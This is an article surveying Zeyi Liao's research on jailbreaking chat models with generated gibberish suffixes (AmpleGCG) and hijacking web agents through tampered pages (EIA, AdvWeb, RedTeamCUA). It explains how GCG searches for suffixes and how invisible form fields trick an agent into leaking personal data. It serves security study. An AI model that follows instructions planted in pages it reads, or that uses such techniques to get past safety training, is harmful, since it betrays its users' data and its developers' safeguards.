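# Zeyi Liao's research on attacking web agents and generating jailbreak suffixes

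## Zeyi Liao and the security problem behind the papers

Zeyi Liao is a PhD student in computer science at Ohio State University who studies how attackers can make language models misbehave. A language model is a program that generates text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Some of Liao's papers are about strings of gibberish that get chat models to answer requests they would normally refuse. Others are about agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can act. A web agent clicks and types on websites to carry out a user's task. A computer-use agent operates a computer, including its files, terminal and browser. Agents read pages that strangers can write on, so an attacker can use a page to make an agent act against its user.

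### Career and papers

Liao came to the field from electronics. The CV that Liao (2024) posted that October lists a bachelor's degree in electronic engineering from Beijing Jiaotong University (2016 to 2020) and a master's in electronic and computer engineering from the University of Southern California (2021 to 2023). Liao spent the last year of the master's as a research assistant to Xiang Ren, who studies natural language processing. In August 2023, Liao began a PhD at Ohio State under Huan Sun, with an expected finish of May 2028 according to the CV. On a personal page, Liao recalled starting the PhD nervously, with "little to no experience in the NLP field and computer science". The March 2026 revision of Liao's most recent security paper still lists Ohio State as the affiliation.

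The same personal page, whose news stops in September 2024, lists two research preferences: revisiting and challenging accepted claims in AI, and looking for the mechanisms beneath surface observations. In August 2024 Liao added, with some delight, that AmpleGCG had turned out to fit both. It does, since it questioned the rule an earlier attack used to pick its best result, then looked for the reason the rule failed. AmpleGCG also reflects an older interest in rare cases, because the gibberish suffixes it generates are about as rare as text gets. Liao had worked with Ren on "long-tail" knowledge, or facts that rarely turn up in training data, and took from it the lesson that rare cases show what a model can really do.

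The security papers, with Liao's part in each, are these:

- February 2024: *A Trembling House of Cards?*, by Mo, Liao and colleagues (2024), a position paper on how attacks on language models might carry over to agents. Liao is second author.
- April 2024: *AmpleGCG*, by Liao and Sun (2024), which trains a model to write adversarial suffixes, the strings that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. Liao is first author.
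- September 2024: *EIA*, by Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024), an attack that steals personal data from web agents through the pages they visit. Liao and Lingbo Mo are joint first authors.
- October 2024: *AmpleGCG-Plus*, by Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024), a stronger version of the suffix generator. Liao and Vishal Kumar are joint first authors.
- 2024, revised 2025: AdvWeb, which trains a model to write the text that misleads a web agent. It appeared at the machine learning conference ICML under a new name, as *AdvAgent*, by Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025). Liao is fourth of eight authors.
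- May 2025: *RedTeamCUA*, by Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), a test environment for computer-use agents. Liao shares first authorship with Jaylen Jones and Linxi Jiang. The project page, Ohio State University's *RedTeamCUA* (2026), lists it as a talk at the 2026 ICLR conference.

Liao has also co-authored work meant to improve or protect agents, including WebGuard, a guardrail for web agents. The bibliography entry *Zeyi Liao* lists at least 22 papers up to October 2025.

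Sun's group both builds and attacks agents. Its page at Ohio State University lists Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks on real websites, and SeeAct, a web agent that works from screenshots. EIA and AdvAgent both attack SeeAct on tasks from Mind2Web. The project page *Huan Sun*, from the funder Schmidt Sciences, cites AmpleGCG and EIA as the groundwork for a further project on testing and securing computer-use agents.

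### Safety training and jailbreaks

A language model first learns to predict text. With only that training, it will continue a dangerous request about as readily as a harmless one, so developers train it further. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The resulting "aligned" model follows its developer's rules, including refusing harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets an aligned model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

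Jailbreaks are possible because refusal is a learned tendency, not a rule that a programmer wrote for the model to check. Kumar and colleagues call alignment "often superficial" and adopt an earlier division of jailbreaks into two types. Some set the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe, for instance through role-play or persuasion. Others use inputs that safety training never covered, and can succeed just by putting a harmful question in the past tense or adding a gibberish suffix.

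Training on human feedback can easily miss gibberish suffixes, because the people who supply the feedback write and judge ordinary language. Nobody could compose a working suffix by hand, so a computer has to search for one. Liao and Sun argue that more feedback of the usual kind would not easily fix this, since such strings hardly ever occur in normal use. Developers can instead add attacks to the training data, which is called adversarial training. Kumar and colleagues accept that this gives a decent balance between safety and usefulness, but only on a large scale. They justify their own work on the grounds that training at that scale needs an efficient way to generate attacks. Such a method also helps attackers.

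### A tampered page

Now suppose that a user asks a web agent to book a flight from Columbus to Los Angeles on May 15, and gives an email address for the ticket. Liao and colleagues use a request much like this one in the EIA paper, where they describe the agent's work as a loop. At each step $t$ the agent produces an action

$$a_t = \pi(s_t, T, A_t)$$

Here $T$ is the user's request, $A_t$ is the list of actions taken so far, and $s_t$ is what the agent can currently observe, which is the page's code and a screenshot. The policy $\pi$ is the language model together with the program around it. An action consists of an element on the page, an operation and a value. When the agent fills in the email address, the element is the email box, the operation is typing, and the value is the address.

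An attacker with access to the airline's page adds a second email box that sends its contents to an outside server, and a line of text that presents it as the right place for the address. The agent types the address into this box and continues with the booking. The user gets the ticket and has no particular reason to look further. In the formula, the attacker has changed only $s_t$, leaving the request and the model as they were.

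This is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent acts against its user's wishes. The name comes from work by Greshake and colleagues in 2023. The EIA paper treats jailbreaks by the user as "direct" prompt injection, so the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" can overlap in the literature. Someone who jailbreaks a chat model is its user and wants something the developer has forbidden, whereas the user in the flight example is the victim and has asked for nothing improper. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent indirect injection, because typing an email address into a box is not a harmful request.

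An agent can follow instructions planted in a web page because the program around the model combines the developer's instructions, the user's request, the record of past actions and the page into a single input, and the model generates its next action from all of it. Markers can show where the user's words end and the page begins, but they are part of the same input, and only training determines how much more weight the model gives to the user's words. RedTeamCUA, a paper by Liao and colleagues, attributes indirect prompt injection to this inability to reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Databases had a similar problem with commands hidden in web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, but an ordinary language model has no separate route for commands.

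An agent trained to ignore every instruction it finds on a page would struggle to book the flight. As the EIA paper points out, web pages are full of instructions the agent needs. Labels explain what a field is for, and hidden descriptions written for screen readers explain what a form does. The agent has to follow the airline's labels while ignoring the attacker's, which can look the same.

### From language models to agents

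*A Trembling House of Cards?* covered both suffixes and tampered pages in one framework before Liao had published an attack of either kind. Mo and colleagues divide an agent into Perception, Brain and Action. Perception takes in text, images and sound. The Brain reasons and plans, using a working memory (the examples and instructions in its current input) and a long-term memory (the model's parameters and a store of documents it can search). Action covers software tools and, for robots, physical movement.

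They then imagine a general-purpose assistant called ULTRON. When a user asks it to find a cheap weekend flight and put it in the calendar, ULTRON takes in the request along with the user's location and budget, breaks the job into steps, browses airline sites, books the flight, and calls the calendar software. An attacker could target any of these stages. The paper describes 12 attack scenarios and pairs them with attacks that researchers had already demonstrated, mostly on standalone language models.

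| Part of the agent | What the attacker does | Known attacks cited in support |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (2 scenarios) | Falsifies product text and reviews, or doctors product images | Altered inputs, including adversarial suffixes |
| Reasoning and planning (2) | Plants deceptive text in a site's responses; exploits the way a harmful job splits into innocent-looking steps | Jailbreaks and prompt injection |
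| Working memory (2) | Supplies fake dialogues in which helper agents agree to skip security checks | Malicious examples in the input |
| Long-term memory (2) | Uses a hidden trigger in the model; poisons the document store | Backdoors and data poisoning |
| Tools (3) | Tampers with a tool's documentation; provokes a wrong call; exploits an insecure tool | False tool descriptions and outputs |
| Physical action (1) | Sends a robot to a sink that does not exist | Distorted camera input |

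The job-splitting scenario shows why an agent could be harder to guard than a chat model. A safety check might flag a request to send out a user's address. But opening the user's profile, finding the address and passing it to software are each ordinary steps, so a check that looks at one step at a time may not detect that together they send the address out.

Mo and colleagues ran no experiments. They argue by analogy that because an agent has a language model at its core, what fools the model should fool the agent. The analogy is good for tampered web pages, since the page goes straight into the model's input. It is much weaker for the robot, because the attacks cited there distort what a robot's camera sees, which has little to do with a misleading sentence about a sink. An insecure banking tool, one of the three tool scenarios, would also endanger a human customer. The analogy also leaves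 out that an agent takes many steps and could catch its own mistake on a later one. Mo and colleagues respond with a scenario in which the attacker writes fake dialogues that imitate the agents' internal debate and supply the reassurance in advance. This is plausible but untested. Their most direct evidence was a pair of early studies in which researchers jailbroke multi-agent systems.

It held up better as an agenda. AmpleGCG followed two months later with the jailbreak suffixes, and EIA seven months later with the tampered web pages. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* still cited it in August 2026.

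### Threat models and success rates

Experimental results depend heavily on the assumed attacker. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In the EIA paper, the attacker does not know the user's request but can rewrite the page's code, either as a dishonest developer of the site or through a contaminated software library that an honest developer installs. In RedTeamCUA, the attacker can only enter text where the site lets people type, such as in a forum comment, a chat message or a shared file. The EIA paper called its threat model realistic, but eight months later RedTeamCUA listed EIA among studies that give the attacker unrealistically full control of the page. Liao is a first author of both papers. EIA's attacker is possible, since sites do get compromised, but RedTeamCUA's attacker needs less access because almost anyone can post a comment.

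Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack reaches its goal. The papers differ in what counts as a test case and how many tries each case allows, so their percentages should not be compared without checking how each was calculated.

AmpleGCG counts a harmful request as broken if any one of the suffixes sampled for it works, and it often samples 200. That makes a large difference. If each try succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries would be

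$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 3% in three tries and about 87% in 200. Real suffixes are not independent, because some requests resist nearly all of them, so the formula is only a guide to the size of the effect. Counting a success when any of 200 suffixes works is a fair measure for an attacker who can keep trying, but a much weaker measure of the risk from a single attempt.

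The papers also rely on automatic judges to decide whether an answer is harmful. Kumar and colleagues found that the judge used for AmpleGCG sometimes counted answers as successful attacks when they did not refuse the request but contained nothing harmful. With 100 suffixes per request against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, AmpleGCG scored 93% under that judge and 81% when a stricter judge also had to agree. Doubling the number of suffixes raised the second figure to 90%.

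RedTeamCUA runs each case three times. In its main results, an attack counts as successful if at least one run ends in the harm the attacker wanted, which a script verifies on the machine. The paper also reports an attempt rate, the share of cases in which the agent starts pursuing the attacker's goal, whether or not it finishes. An agent that tries to delete a file but gets the command wrong counts toward the attempt rate but not the attack success rate (ASR).

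The web-agent papers measure attack success per step, not per completed task. EIA counts a success when the agent chooses the planted box and types text that matches the user's real data almost exactly. Xu and colleagues count one only when the agent's action exactly matches the attacker's intended element, operation and value. A flight booking may ask for a name, an email address and a card number in separate steps, and a tampered site can repeat the attack at each one.

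## Experiments on chat models: AmpleGCG and AmpleGCG-Plus

AmpleGCG builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding adversarial suffixes that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG is a white-box attack: the attacker needs the target model's weights and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Given a harmful request, GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its answer agreeably, with words like "Sure, here is how to". The quantity it tries to minimise, called the loss, is

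$$L = -\log p(y \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix})$$

Here $y$ is the agreeable opening and $p$ is the probability that the model produces it. A loss of zero would mean that the model always produces this opening.

The search starts from an arbitrary suffix of 20 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to find possible replacement tokens for every position. It then builds 256 candidate suffixes with one token changed in each, measures their losses and keeps the best one for the next step. Liao and Sun ran the search for 500 steps, or 1,000 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, after which GCG returned the suffix with the lowest loss. An attacker can run the search on a single request, or on several at once to get a "universal" suffix meant for any request.

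### Why a low loss can end in refusal

The loss is a sum over the tokens of the opening:

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix},\ y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each term in the loss assumes that the model has already produced the earlier tokens. After "Sure, here", the model is very likely to write "is", so a suffix can make every token likely except the first. Suppose the opening has ten tokens. Suffix A gives the first token a probability of 5% and the other nine 99% each, for a loss of about 3.1. Suffix B gives all ten a probability of 70%, for a loss of about 3.6. GCG selects A because its loss is lower. But the model will usually start with "Sure" when given B and with some other word, probably "Sorry", when given A. Because the model generates each token from what it has written so far, a refusal that has begun tends to continue.

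Liao and Sun found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They took low-loss suffixes that had failed and checked how highly the model ranked each token of the intended opening. The first token ranked much lower than the later ones, which were at or near the top. The failures persisted even when they gave the first few tokens more weight in the loss, so the first token may not fully explain them.

They stopped relying on the loss and tested every candidate on 30 requests from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the lowest-loss suffix worked for 20% of the requests, while at least one candidate worked for 77%. On Vicuna-7B, an open model with weaker safety training, testing every candidate raised the success rate from 93% to 100%. Each request that succeeded on Llama-2 had more than 12,000 working suffixes on average, nearly all of which GCG would have discarded.

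The comparison is uneven because it sets one try against many (about 192,000 per request in a later run of the same procedure). It shows that working suffixes are plentiful, but it doesn't provide a better way to pick one in advance. Liao and Sun found that suffixes with a lower loss were still more likely to work.

### Training the generator

Liao and Sun used the many working suffixes to train a model that could produce more. They ran the search on 445 AdvBench requests, saved every candidate suffix, then used two automatic judges to discard those that failed. One judge checked for refusal phrases, and the other, a model called Beaver-Cost, scored how harmful the answer was. For 318 requests, they had suffixes that worked on both Llama-2 and Vicuna. Because candidates from the same step are nearly identical, they sampled up to 200 per request across the range of losses. For the Llama-2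 version, this gave about 58,000 request-suffix pairs, which they used to train a copy of Llama-2-7B to write a suffix for a given request. AdvWeb later applied a similar idea to web agents.

The generator, AmpleGCG, needs no gradients from its target once it is trained. Liao and Sun tested it on 100 AdvBench requests that were not in the training data, with these results against Llama-2-7B-Chat:

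| Method | Suffixes tried per request | Requests broken | Working suffixes per request | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one universal suffix | 1 | 39% | 1 | 6 hours |
| GCG, all retained universal suffixes | 257 | 94% | 30.1 | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83% | 4.5 | 50 seconds |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 11.0 | 6 minutes |
| AmpleGCG | 1,000 | 100% | 37.7 | 35 minutes |

Most of the rise from 39% to 99% comes from trying many suffixes, since GCG itself reaches 94% when it keeps the 257 suffixes it would otherwise discard. Individually, those suffixes worked more often than AmpleGCG's: about 12% of them succeeded on a typical request, compared with 5% of AmpleGCG's when it also had 257 tries. AmpleGCG still succeeded on a few more requests, probably because its suffixes are more varied.

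The 94% may be a little high. Liao and Sun report that the 257 suffixes broke 80% of the 56 hard requests in the test set, on which the single-request version of GCG had failed. That leaves 11 failures among the hard requests alone, but a score of 94% means only six failures in total. The generator has a clearer lead on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful questions in categories such as tax fraud and defamation. It broke 99% of these with 200 suffixes, compared with 80% for GCG's 257.

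The saving in time is also smaller than it appears in the table. GCG's six hours are needed only once, because anyone can reuse a universal suffix. AmpleGCG's six minutes exclude the time spent collecting its training data. The single-request search took 122 hours for the 100 test requests, so at that rate the 445 training requests would have taken more than 500 hours.

To attack closed models, Liao and Sun trained another version of the generator on suffixes that worked on four open models at once, two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. They tested it on 50 requests. With 200 suffixes per request, GPT-3.5 (the January 2024 version) complied with 92% of them, and the reported figure was 99% when a short agreeable phrase was added. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's output, which may partly explain why the attack transferred so well. GPT-4 complied with three requests (6%) with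 200 suffixes and six (12%) with 400. Liao and Sun suspected that GPT-3.5 had become less safe as it became more capable, but GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5 and far harder to break.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

About 11 successes in 200 tries is a rate of 5.5% per try. If every try on every request had that chance, the share of requests broken would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^{200} \approx 99.999\%$$

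If suffixes succeeded independently of one another, the attack would fail on only about one request in 80,000. In the experiment it failed on one in 100. A single failure is weak evidence, but the gap is much wider with fewer tries. With 50 suffixes, the average success rate per suffix was 8.9%, which predicts that the attack would succeed on 99% of requests. It succeeded on 83%.

The more natural explanation for the shortfall is that some requests are harder to jailbreak than others. Suppose that a quarter of them had a 1% chance of success per try and the rest had 10%. Every try would then fail for about 16% of requests after 50 tries, 9% after 100 and 3% after 200. The observed figures were 17%, 7% and 1%, which is fairly close for such a crude model. Suffixes vary too, and *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports a wide range of strength among 1,200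 GCG suffixes built on the small open model Gemma-2-2B. But that variation can't account for the shortfall, because a mix of strong and weak suffixes makes at least one success more likely than equally strong suffixes with the same average success rate would.

So the 99% includes both requests that Llama-2 answered after a few tries and requests that took a hundred or more. A service that blocked users after ten failed attempts would stop most attacks with the hard requests, but far fewer with the easy ones.

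### AmpleGCG-Plus

Kumar and colleagues set out to get more from each try. They trained several versions of the generator and compared them on 50 requests, with 100 suffixes each:

| Starting model | Training data | Filter | Requests broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Sample (58,000 pairs) | Beaver-Cost | 78% |
| Untrained | All (6.6 million pairs) | Beaver-Cost | 74% |
| Pretrained | Sample | Beaver-Cost | 93% |
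| Pretrained | All | Beaver-Cost | 96% |
| Pretrained | All that passed the stricter filter (5.1 million pairs) | HarmBench classifier | 99% |

Pretraining on ordinary language helps a model write gibberish, which is a little surprising. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model is better at grouping similar requests and so at matching each group with the kind of suffix that works on it. They didn't test this explanation. The effect of pretraining is 15 to 22 points, which is large enough to take seriously. The gains from more data and stricter filtering are about three points each, or one or two of the 50 requests. This comparison used Beaver-Cost, the more lenient of the two judges.

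Beaver-Cost's leniency also affects the headline results, and it accounts for the 12-point drop in AmpleGCG's score when a second judge had to agree. In one case, Beaver-Cost wrongly counted an answer as a success when Llama-2, asked for a botnet, had only explained a piece of programming notation from the suffix. Under the two-judge rule, AmpleGCG-Plus scored 90% at 100 tries, compared with 81% for AmpleGCG.

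Scoring by refusal phrases alone, as the original GCG paper did, can inflate results even more. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against a very small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The attack succeeded 93% of the time when scored by refusal phrases and 63% when GPT-4o judged the answers. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list seven jailbreak papers that use a mixture of criteria, including whether the answer avoids refusing, is harmful or breaks a company's policy. They propose counting an attack as successful only if the model gives a complete, on-topic answer to the original question.

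With 200 suffixes, AmpleGCG-Plus got GPT-4 to comply with 12% of 50 harmful requests, or 22% when an agreeable phrase was added. AmpleGCG succeeded on 6% in both cases. AmpleGCG-Plus was also trained on 366 requests instead of 140, so the improvement can't be attributed to the stricter filter alone. On GPT-4o, a newer model, the success rate was 16% for AmpleGCG and 18% for AmpleGCG-Plus, a difference of one request.

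Kumar and colleagues also tested a defence called circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, while circuit-breaker training diverts the internal activity that goes with harmful output, so that the answer breaks down even if the model doesn't refuse. With 200 suffixes per request, AmpleGCG-Plus failed on all 100 test requests. Kumar and colleagues then ran all 520 AdvBench requests, and the attack succeeded on 10. None of the 10 could have come from the original test set, so some or all had probably supplied training data. In total, 65 of roughly 104,000 suffixes worked, or one in 1,600.

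This is a good result for the defence, but the generator was trained on the undefended Llama-2. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) changed the search objective to directly target the model's tendency to refuse. Their attack, IRIS, succeeded 25% of the time against circuit breakers, compared with 2.5% for plain GCG.

### Do gibberish suffixes still work?

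Liao and Sun chose gibberish because they expected it to outlast other jailbreaks. They argued that role-play and persuasion rely on a model's ability to follow instructions, which developers can also use to impose stricter rules, and that broader training data can deal with requests in unusual languages or formats. They thought neither remedy would easily work against gibberish, which people can also produce with few resources using open models. In August 2024, they added in notes on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that a trustworthy system should be robust to both natural language and gibberish.

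Ordinary GCG suffixes are such strange text that a filter can stop them by blocking messages with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns very low probability. However, Liao and Sun showed that a simple filter of this kind can be evaded.

The best evidence on AmpleGCG itself is a retest by Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They allowed 15 tries for each of 100 harmful requests, using five suffixes three times each. They also sent each request 15 times without a suffix.

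| Target | Plain request | With AmpleGCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 5% |

The table covers only five suffixes, far fewer than 200, so it understates what a persistent attacker could do. Even so, the suffixes added little on Llama-3.1 and nothing on Claude Sonnet 4. The plain-request column shows that GPT-3.5 complied with more than half of these requests without an attack, so the suffixes account for only part of its result.

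Readable attacks did much better in the same study, the reverse of what Liao and Sun expected. One that buries the harmful request in a longer piece of text succeeded on 98% of requests on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4, with 36 tries. In pilot runs, Luo and Han found that attacks had almost no success on the strongest commercial models, and they credit the providers' safety mechanisms. A commercial service can screen messages before and after the model sees them, so these runs don't show whether the models themselves have learned to resist gibberish.

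Researchers can test an open model without such screening. When Tan and colleagues ran GCG directly on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model from 2025, it succeeded on 4% of AdvBench requests and 12% of harmful coding requests. Their search was short, at 200 steps, which may have lowered these rates. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) found GCG no better than a plain request on Gemma and Llama-3.1, but warns that its own version of GCG may be weak. Published success rates for GCG on the same Llama-2 model range from 24% to 88%, so a single low score is weak evidence that a model resists GCG.

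Transfer between models also seems unreliable. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) found that suffixes built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model failed to transfer even to the 13-billion-parameter version. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted GCG to hijack agents. Their attacks worked in 24% of cases on the small open model Qwen3-4B but did not transfer to GPT-5.

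The main evidence on the other side is IRIS, which Huang, Shah and colleagues report transferred to GPT-4o 76% of the time and to o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model released in 2025, 66% of the time. AmpleGCG-Plus had an 18% success rate on GPT-4o a few months earlier, so much of GPT-4o's apparent robustness was due to the weakness of the attack. Search methods continue to improve. *Claudini* (2026) describes optimisers designed by Anthropic's Claude that reach a lower loss than GCG, though a lower loss does not guarantee a jailbreak.

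AmpleGCG as released is therefore of little use against the leading commercial services. It is less clear whether models can now resist gibberish suffixes in general, because both generators are static attacks that learned from 2023 models. A fair test would retrain one of them on a current open model.

### Releasing the generators

In April 2024 Liao and Sun planned not to release the trained generator publicly because, they said, malicious users could quickly use it to attack both open and commercial models. They would publish the code for the expanded GCG search, and might give the generator to verified organisations on request. In October, the AmpleGCG-Plus paper announced a public release of the new models and their training data.

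The change was smaller than it sounds, because Kumar and colleagues also call the release "controlled" and require users to state their research affiliation and purpose. Anyone can see the files listed on AmpleGCG's Hugging Face page, but to download them, users must share their contact details and agree to use the model only for safety research. The page also limits access to people and organisations with verified identities. On the project's code page, Liao and Sun also make access provisional and subject to their discretion. The biggest expansion came in August 2024, when they offered researchers the raw data behind the generators, with millions of suffixes and a record of which had worked.

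Kumar and colleagues judged the added risk to be low because GCG's code and the AmpleGCG models were already out. Liao and Sun had likewise pointed to GCG's public code, so each release helped to justify the next. But the AmpleGCG models were only partly available, since people had to apply for them. These restrictions would not stop a capable attacker, because anyone with enough computing power can use the published search code to collect suffixes and train a similar generator. They mainly keep out people who want a finished tool. The arrangement has worked for outside researchers. Luo and Han, for example, got their suffixes by running the generator from Hugging Face.

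## Experiments on tampered web pages: EIA and AdvWeb

EIA (Environmental Injection Attack) and AdvWeb both hide text in a web page to mislead a web agent called SeeAct. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), an Ohio State team that includes Huan Sun, introduced SeeAct in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*. SeeAct runs on a model that accepts images and text, originally OpenAI's GPT-4V. How SeeAct reads a page explains most of EIA's results.

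A page's HTML, the code that defines its text, boxes and buttons, is long and cluttered. One page that Zheng and colleagues measured would take about 186,000 tokens as HTML but only 1,445 as a screenshot. SeeAct therefore uses the screenshot for its first stage, planning, in which the model describes the next action in words, such as typing the user's email address into the email box. In the second stage, grounding, the model finds that box in the HTML. A smaller model first shortlists 50 elements, and the main model then chooses among them by answering a series of multiple-choice questions.

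With $T$ for the user's request and $A_t$ for the actions so far, as in the flight example, the two stages are

$$d_t = \pi_1(i_t, T, A_t)$$

$$a_t = \pi_2(i_t, h_t, d_t, T, A_t)$$

Here $i_t$ is the screenshot, $h_t$ is the HTML, $d_t$ is the description in words and $a_t$ is the action. The HTML appears only in the grounding formula, so text in the HTML that is invisible on the screen can affect how the agent carries out its plan, but not the plan itself.

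### Stealing one personal detail

In EIA, the attacker adds an extra field to the page to collect a detail such as the user's name or email address. Liao and colleagues tested two kinds of injection. One adds a new form with a line, either ordinary text or a description for screen readers, that presents the form as the right place for the detail. The other copies the real field, including its style and naming, and puts the misleading line in the copy's description. In both cases the added field is fully transparent. Once the agent types into it, a script sends the text to the attacker and removes the field so that the agent can carry on with its task.

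The test pages came from Mind2Web, a dataset of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, with saved pages and a record of the correct action at each step. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to find steps that involve personal information, checked them by hand and kept 177. The personal details were fictional. For each step, they set up the page as it would look after the correct earlier actions, planted a field at one of eight positions, and recorded what the agent did next. They ran SeeAct on GPT-4V and on two open LLaVA models. The table gives the average success rate across the eight positions, with the rate for the best position in brackets.

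| Model | Steps correct without an attack | New form, ordinary text | New form, hidden description | Copied field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 78% | 45% (67%) | 44% (58%) | 38% (70%) |
| LLaVA, 72 billion parameters | 55% | 35% (49%) | 22% (41%) | 18% (43%) |
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 10% | 11% (16%) | 6% (8%) | 5% (9%) |

The 70% success rate is for a copied field placed just above the real one. The same copy succeeded 25% of the time just below the real field and 4% at the bottom of the page. Liao and colleagues suggest that the model tends to pick the option it reads first. This fits the results for the copied field, since two nearly identical options differ in little besides position. The new form with ordinary text did about equally well just above and just below the real field (67% and 66%), perhaps because its label stands out more.

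The 70% figure is the best of 24 combinations for GPT-4V, so the averages better indicate what an attacker would achieve by placing the field carelessly. But a competent attacker would pick a good position, and the one just above the real field worked well for all three versions.

The smallest model gave away details on up to 16% of steps, although it handled only 10% correctly without an attack. The planted line may have helped it by describing the box's purpose more clearly than the real page did.

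### Stealing the whole request

EIA's attacker may also want the user's full request, word for word. For a flight, this could include the route, date and email address. With invisible text, this attack failed every time, on all three models and at all eight positions. Liao and colleagues found that the agents sometimes chose the planted field but then typed something other than the full request. The page looked normal during the planning stage, so the agents still planned to enter the user's name or email address, and they followed that plan in the grounding stage.

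The text reaches the planning stage only if it appears in the screenshot. When Liao and colleagues made it faintly visible, GPT-4V leaked the full request on up to 16% of steps. The two LLaVA models still never leaked it, which the researchers attribute to GPT-4V being better at reading text in images and following instructions.

According to the paper, the attack strategies apply to any agent that uses screenshots, HTML or both. But by its own reasoning, invisible text could not mislead an agent that uses only screenshots. Other attacks can mislead such an agent. In *EnvInjection*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) changed the colours of a page's pixels by amounts meant to be too small for people to notice. Agents built on five small open models then clicked where the attacker wanted about 97% of the time. The attack requires the model's weights, and they did not test it on closed models.

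### Scanners and warnings

VirusTotal, a service that checks files and websites for malware, flagged none of the tampered pages. Liao and colleagues explain that scanners look for malicious code, whereas their attack inserts harmless-looking sentences. But the attack also needs a script that sends the typed text to an outside server, and a scanner could be built to look for that script.

They also added a warning about prompt injection to the agent's instructions, which barely changed the success rates. They tried three versions, but these were close paraphrases, so the experiment effectively tested one defence. The warning told the agent to rely on what the screenshot shows, and an agent that did so would never type into an invisible box. In the grounding stage, however, SeeAct's model chooses from snippets of HTML, and it may have no easy way to distinguish visible elements from invisible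 ones.

The program around the model could check this instead. Liao and colleagues object that many legitimate elements start out invisible, for example because they fade in, and that removing them all would break some websites. A narrower rule would have the agent refuse to type into a text box that is invisible at that moment, which people rarely have a reason to do either. This might avoid most of the damage, but it would not stop the faintly visible version.

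### Human supervision

Liao and colleagues recommend matching supervision to the task. An agent that enters personal information should be closely supervised and ask permission first, while one that only looks things up can have more freedom. They also note that a user who is driving can't watch the screen while an agent books a flight, and that constant checking takes away much of the benefit of having an agent. Looking things up isn't entirely safe either, since the faintly visible attack can reveal what the user is searching for.

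People may also miss the tampering. Automatic placement sometimes left a strange white gap, but Liao and colleagues show five altered pages that look almost the same as the originals. Choosing a suitable standard position was enough for four of them, and the fifth needed some adjustment by hand. SeeAct leaked the detail on four of the five pages. In a talk at ICLR, Liao showed the audience two versions of a page and asked which had been attacked.

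The paper doesn't include a user study, and a quiz doesn't replace one. Research on dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, offers some indirect evidence. *SusBench* (2025) added dark patterns to shopping websites, and 25 of 29 participants thought they were part of the original sites. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared people working alone with people supervising Operator, OpenAI's web agent. The supervisors avoided the manipulation more often in 14 of 16 tasks, frequently by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected. But they noticed fewer of the dark patterns, because they focused on what the agent was doing.

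So supervision can help even when people don't recognise the trick. It would probably help less against EIA, where the agent does what the user expects. If the agent asked permission to enter an email address to book a flight, most users would say yes, because the booking needs one. To be useful, the request would have to show which box the address is going into and where that box sends it.

### What control of the page already allows

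An attacker who controls a page has little need to fool an agent, because ordinary malicious code can record whatever a visitor types into the real fields. Liao and colleagues accept this point for the theft of individual details. Such code would capture a detail whenever the agent completed the step correctly, which GPT-4V did 78% of the time, compared with a best success rate of 70% for EIA.

Liao and colleagues reply that ordinary attacks cannot obtain the full request, since the user gives it to the agent and nobody types it on the page. This is correct, but it makes the case for EIA's novelty depend on its weakest result, the 16%. The full request may also reveal little extra in these tests. They say that they studied users who supply only the information a task needs, and an airline's page would receive most of that anyway during a booking. The danger would be greater if the request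 also mentioned the user's budget or the reason for the trip.

An attacker would also need a way to gain control of a page. A dishonest developer could fit the planted field neatly to a particular page. An attacker could also contaminate a software library, and for this route Liao and colleagues cite the backdoor discovered in 2024 in XZ Utils, a component of many Linux systems. A library installed on many websites would give the attack wider reach but make it harder to hide, because the library would have to fit the field to each page automatically, and automatic placement is what left the white gaps.

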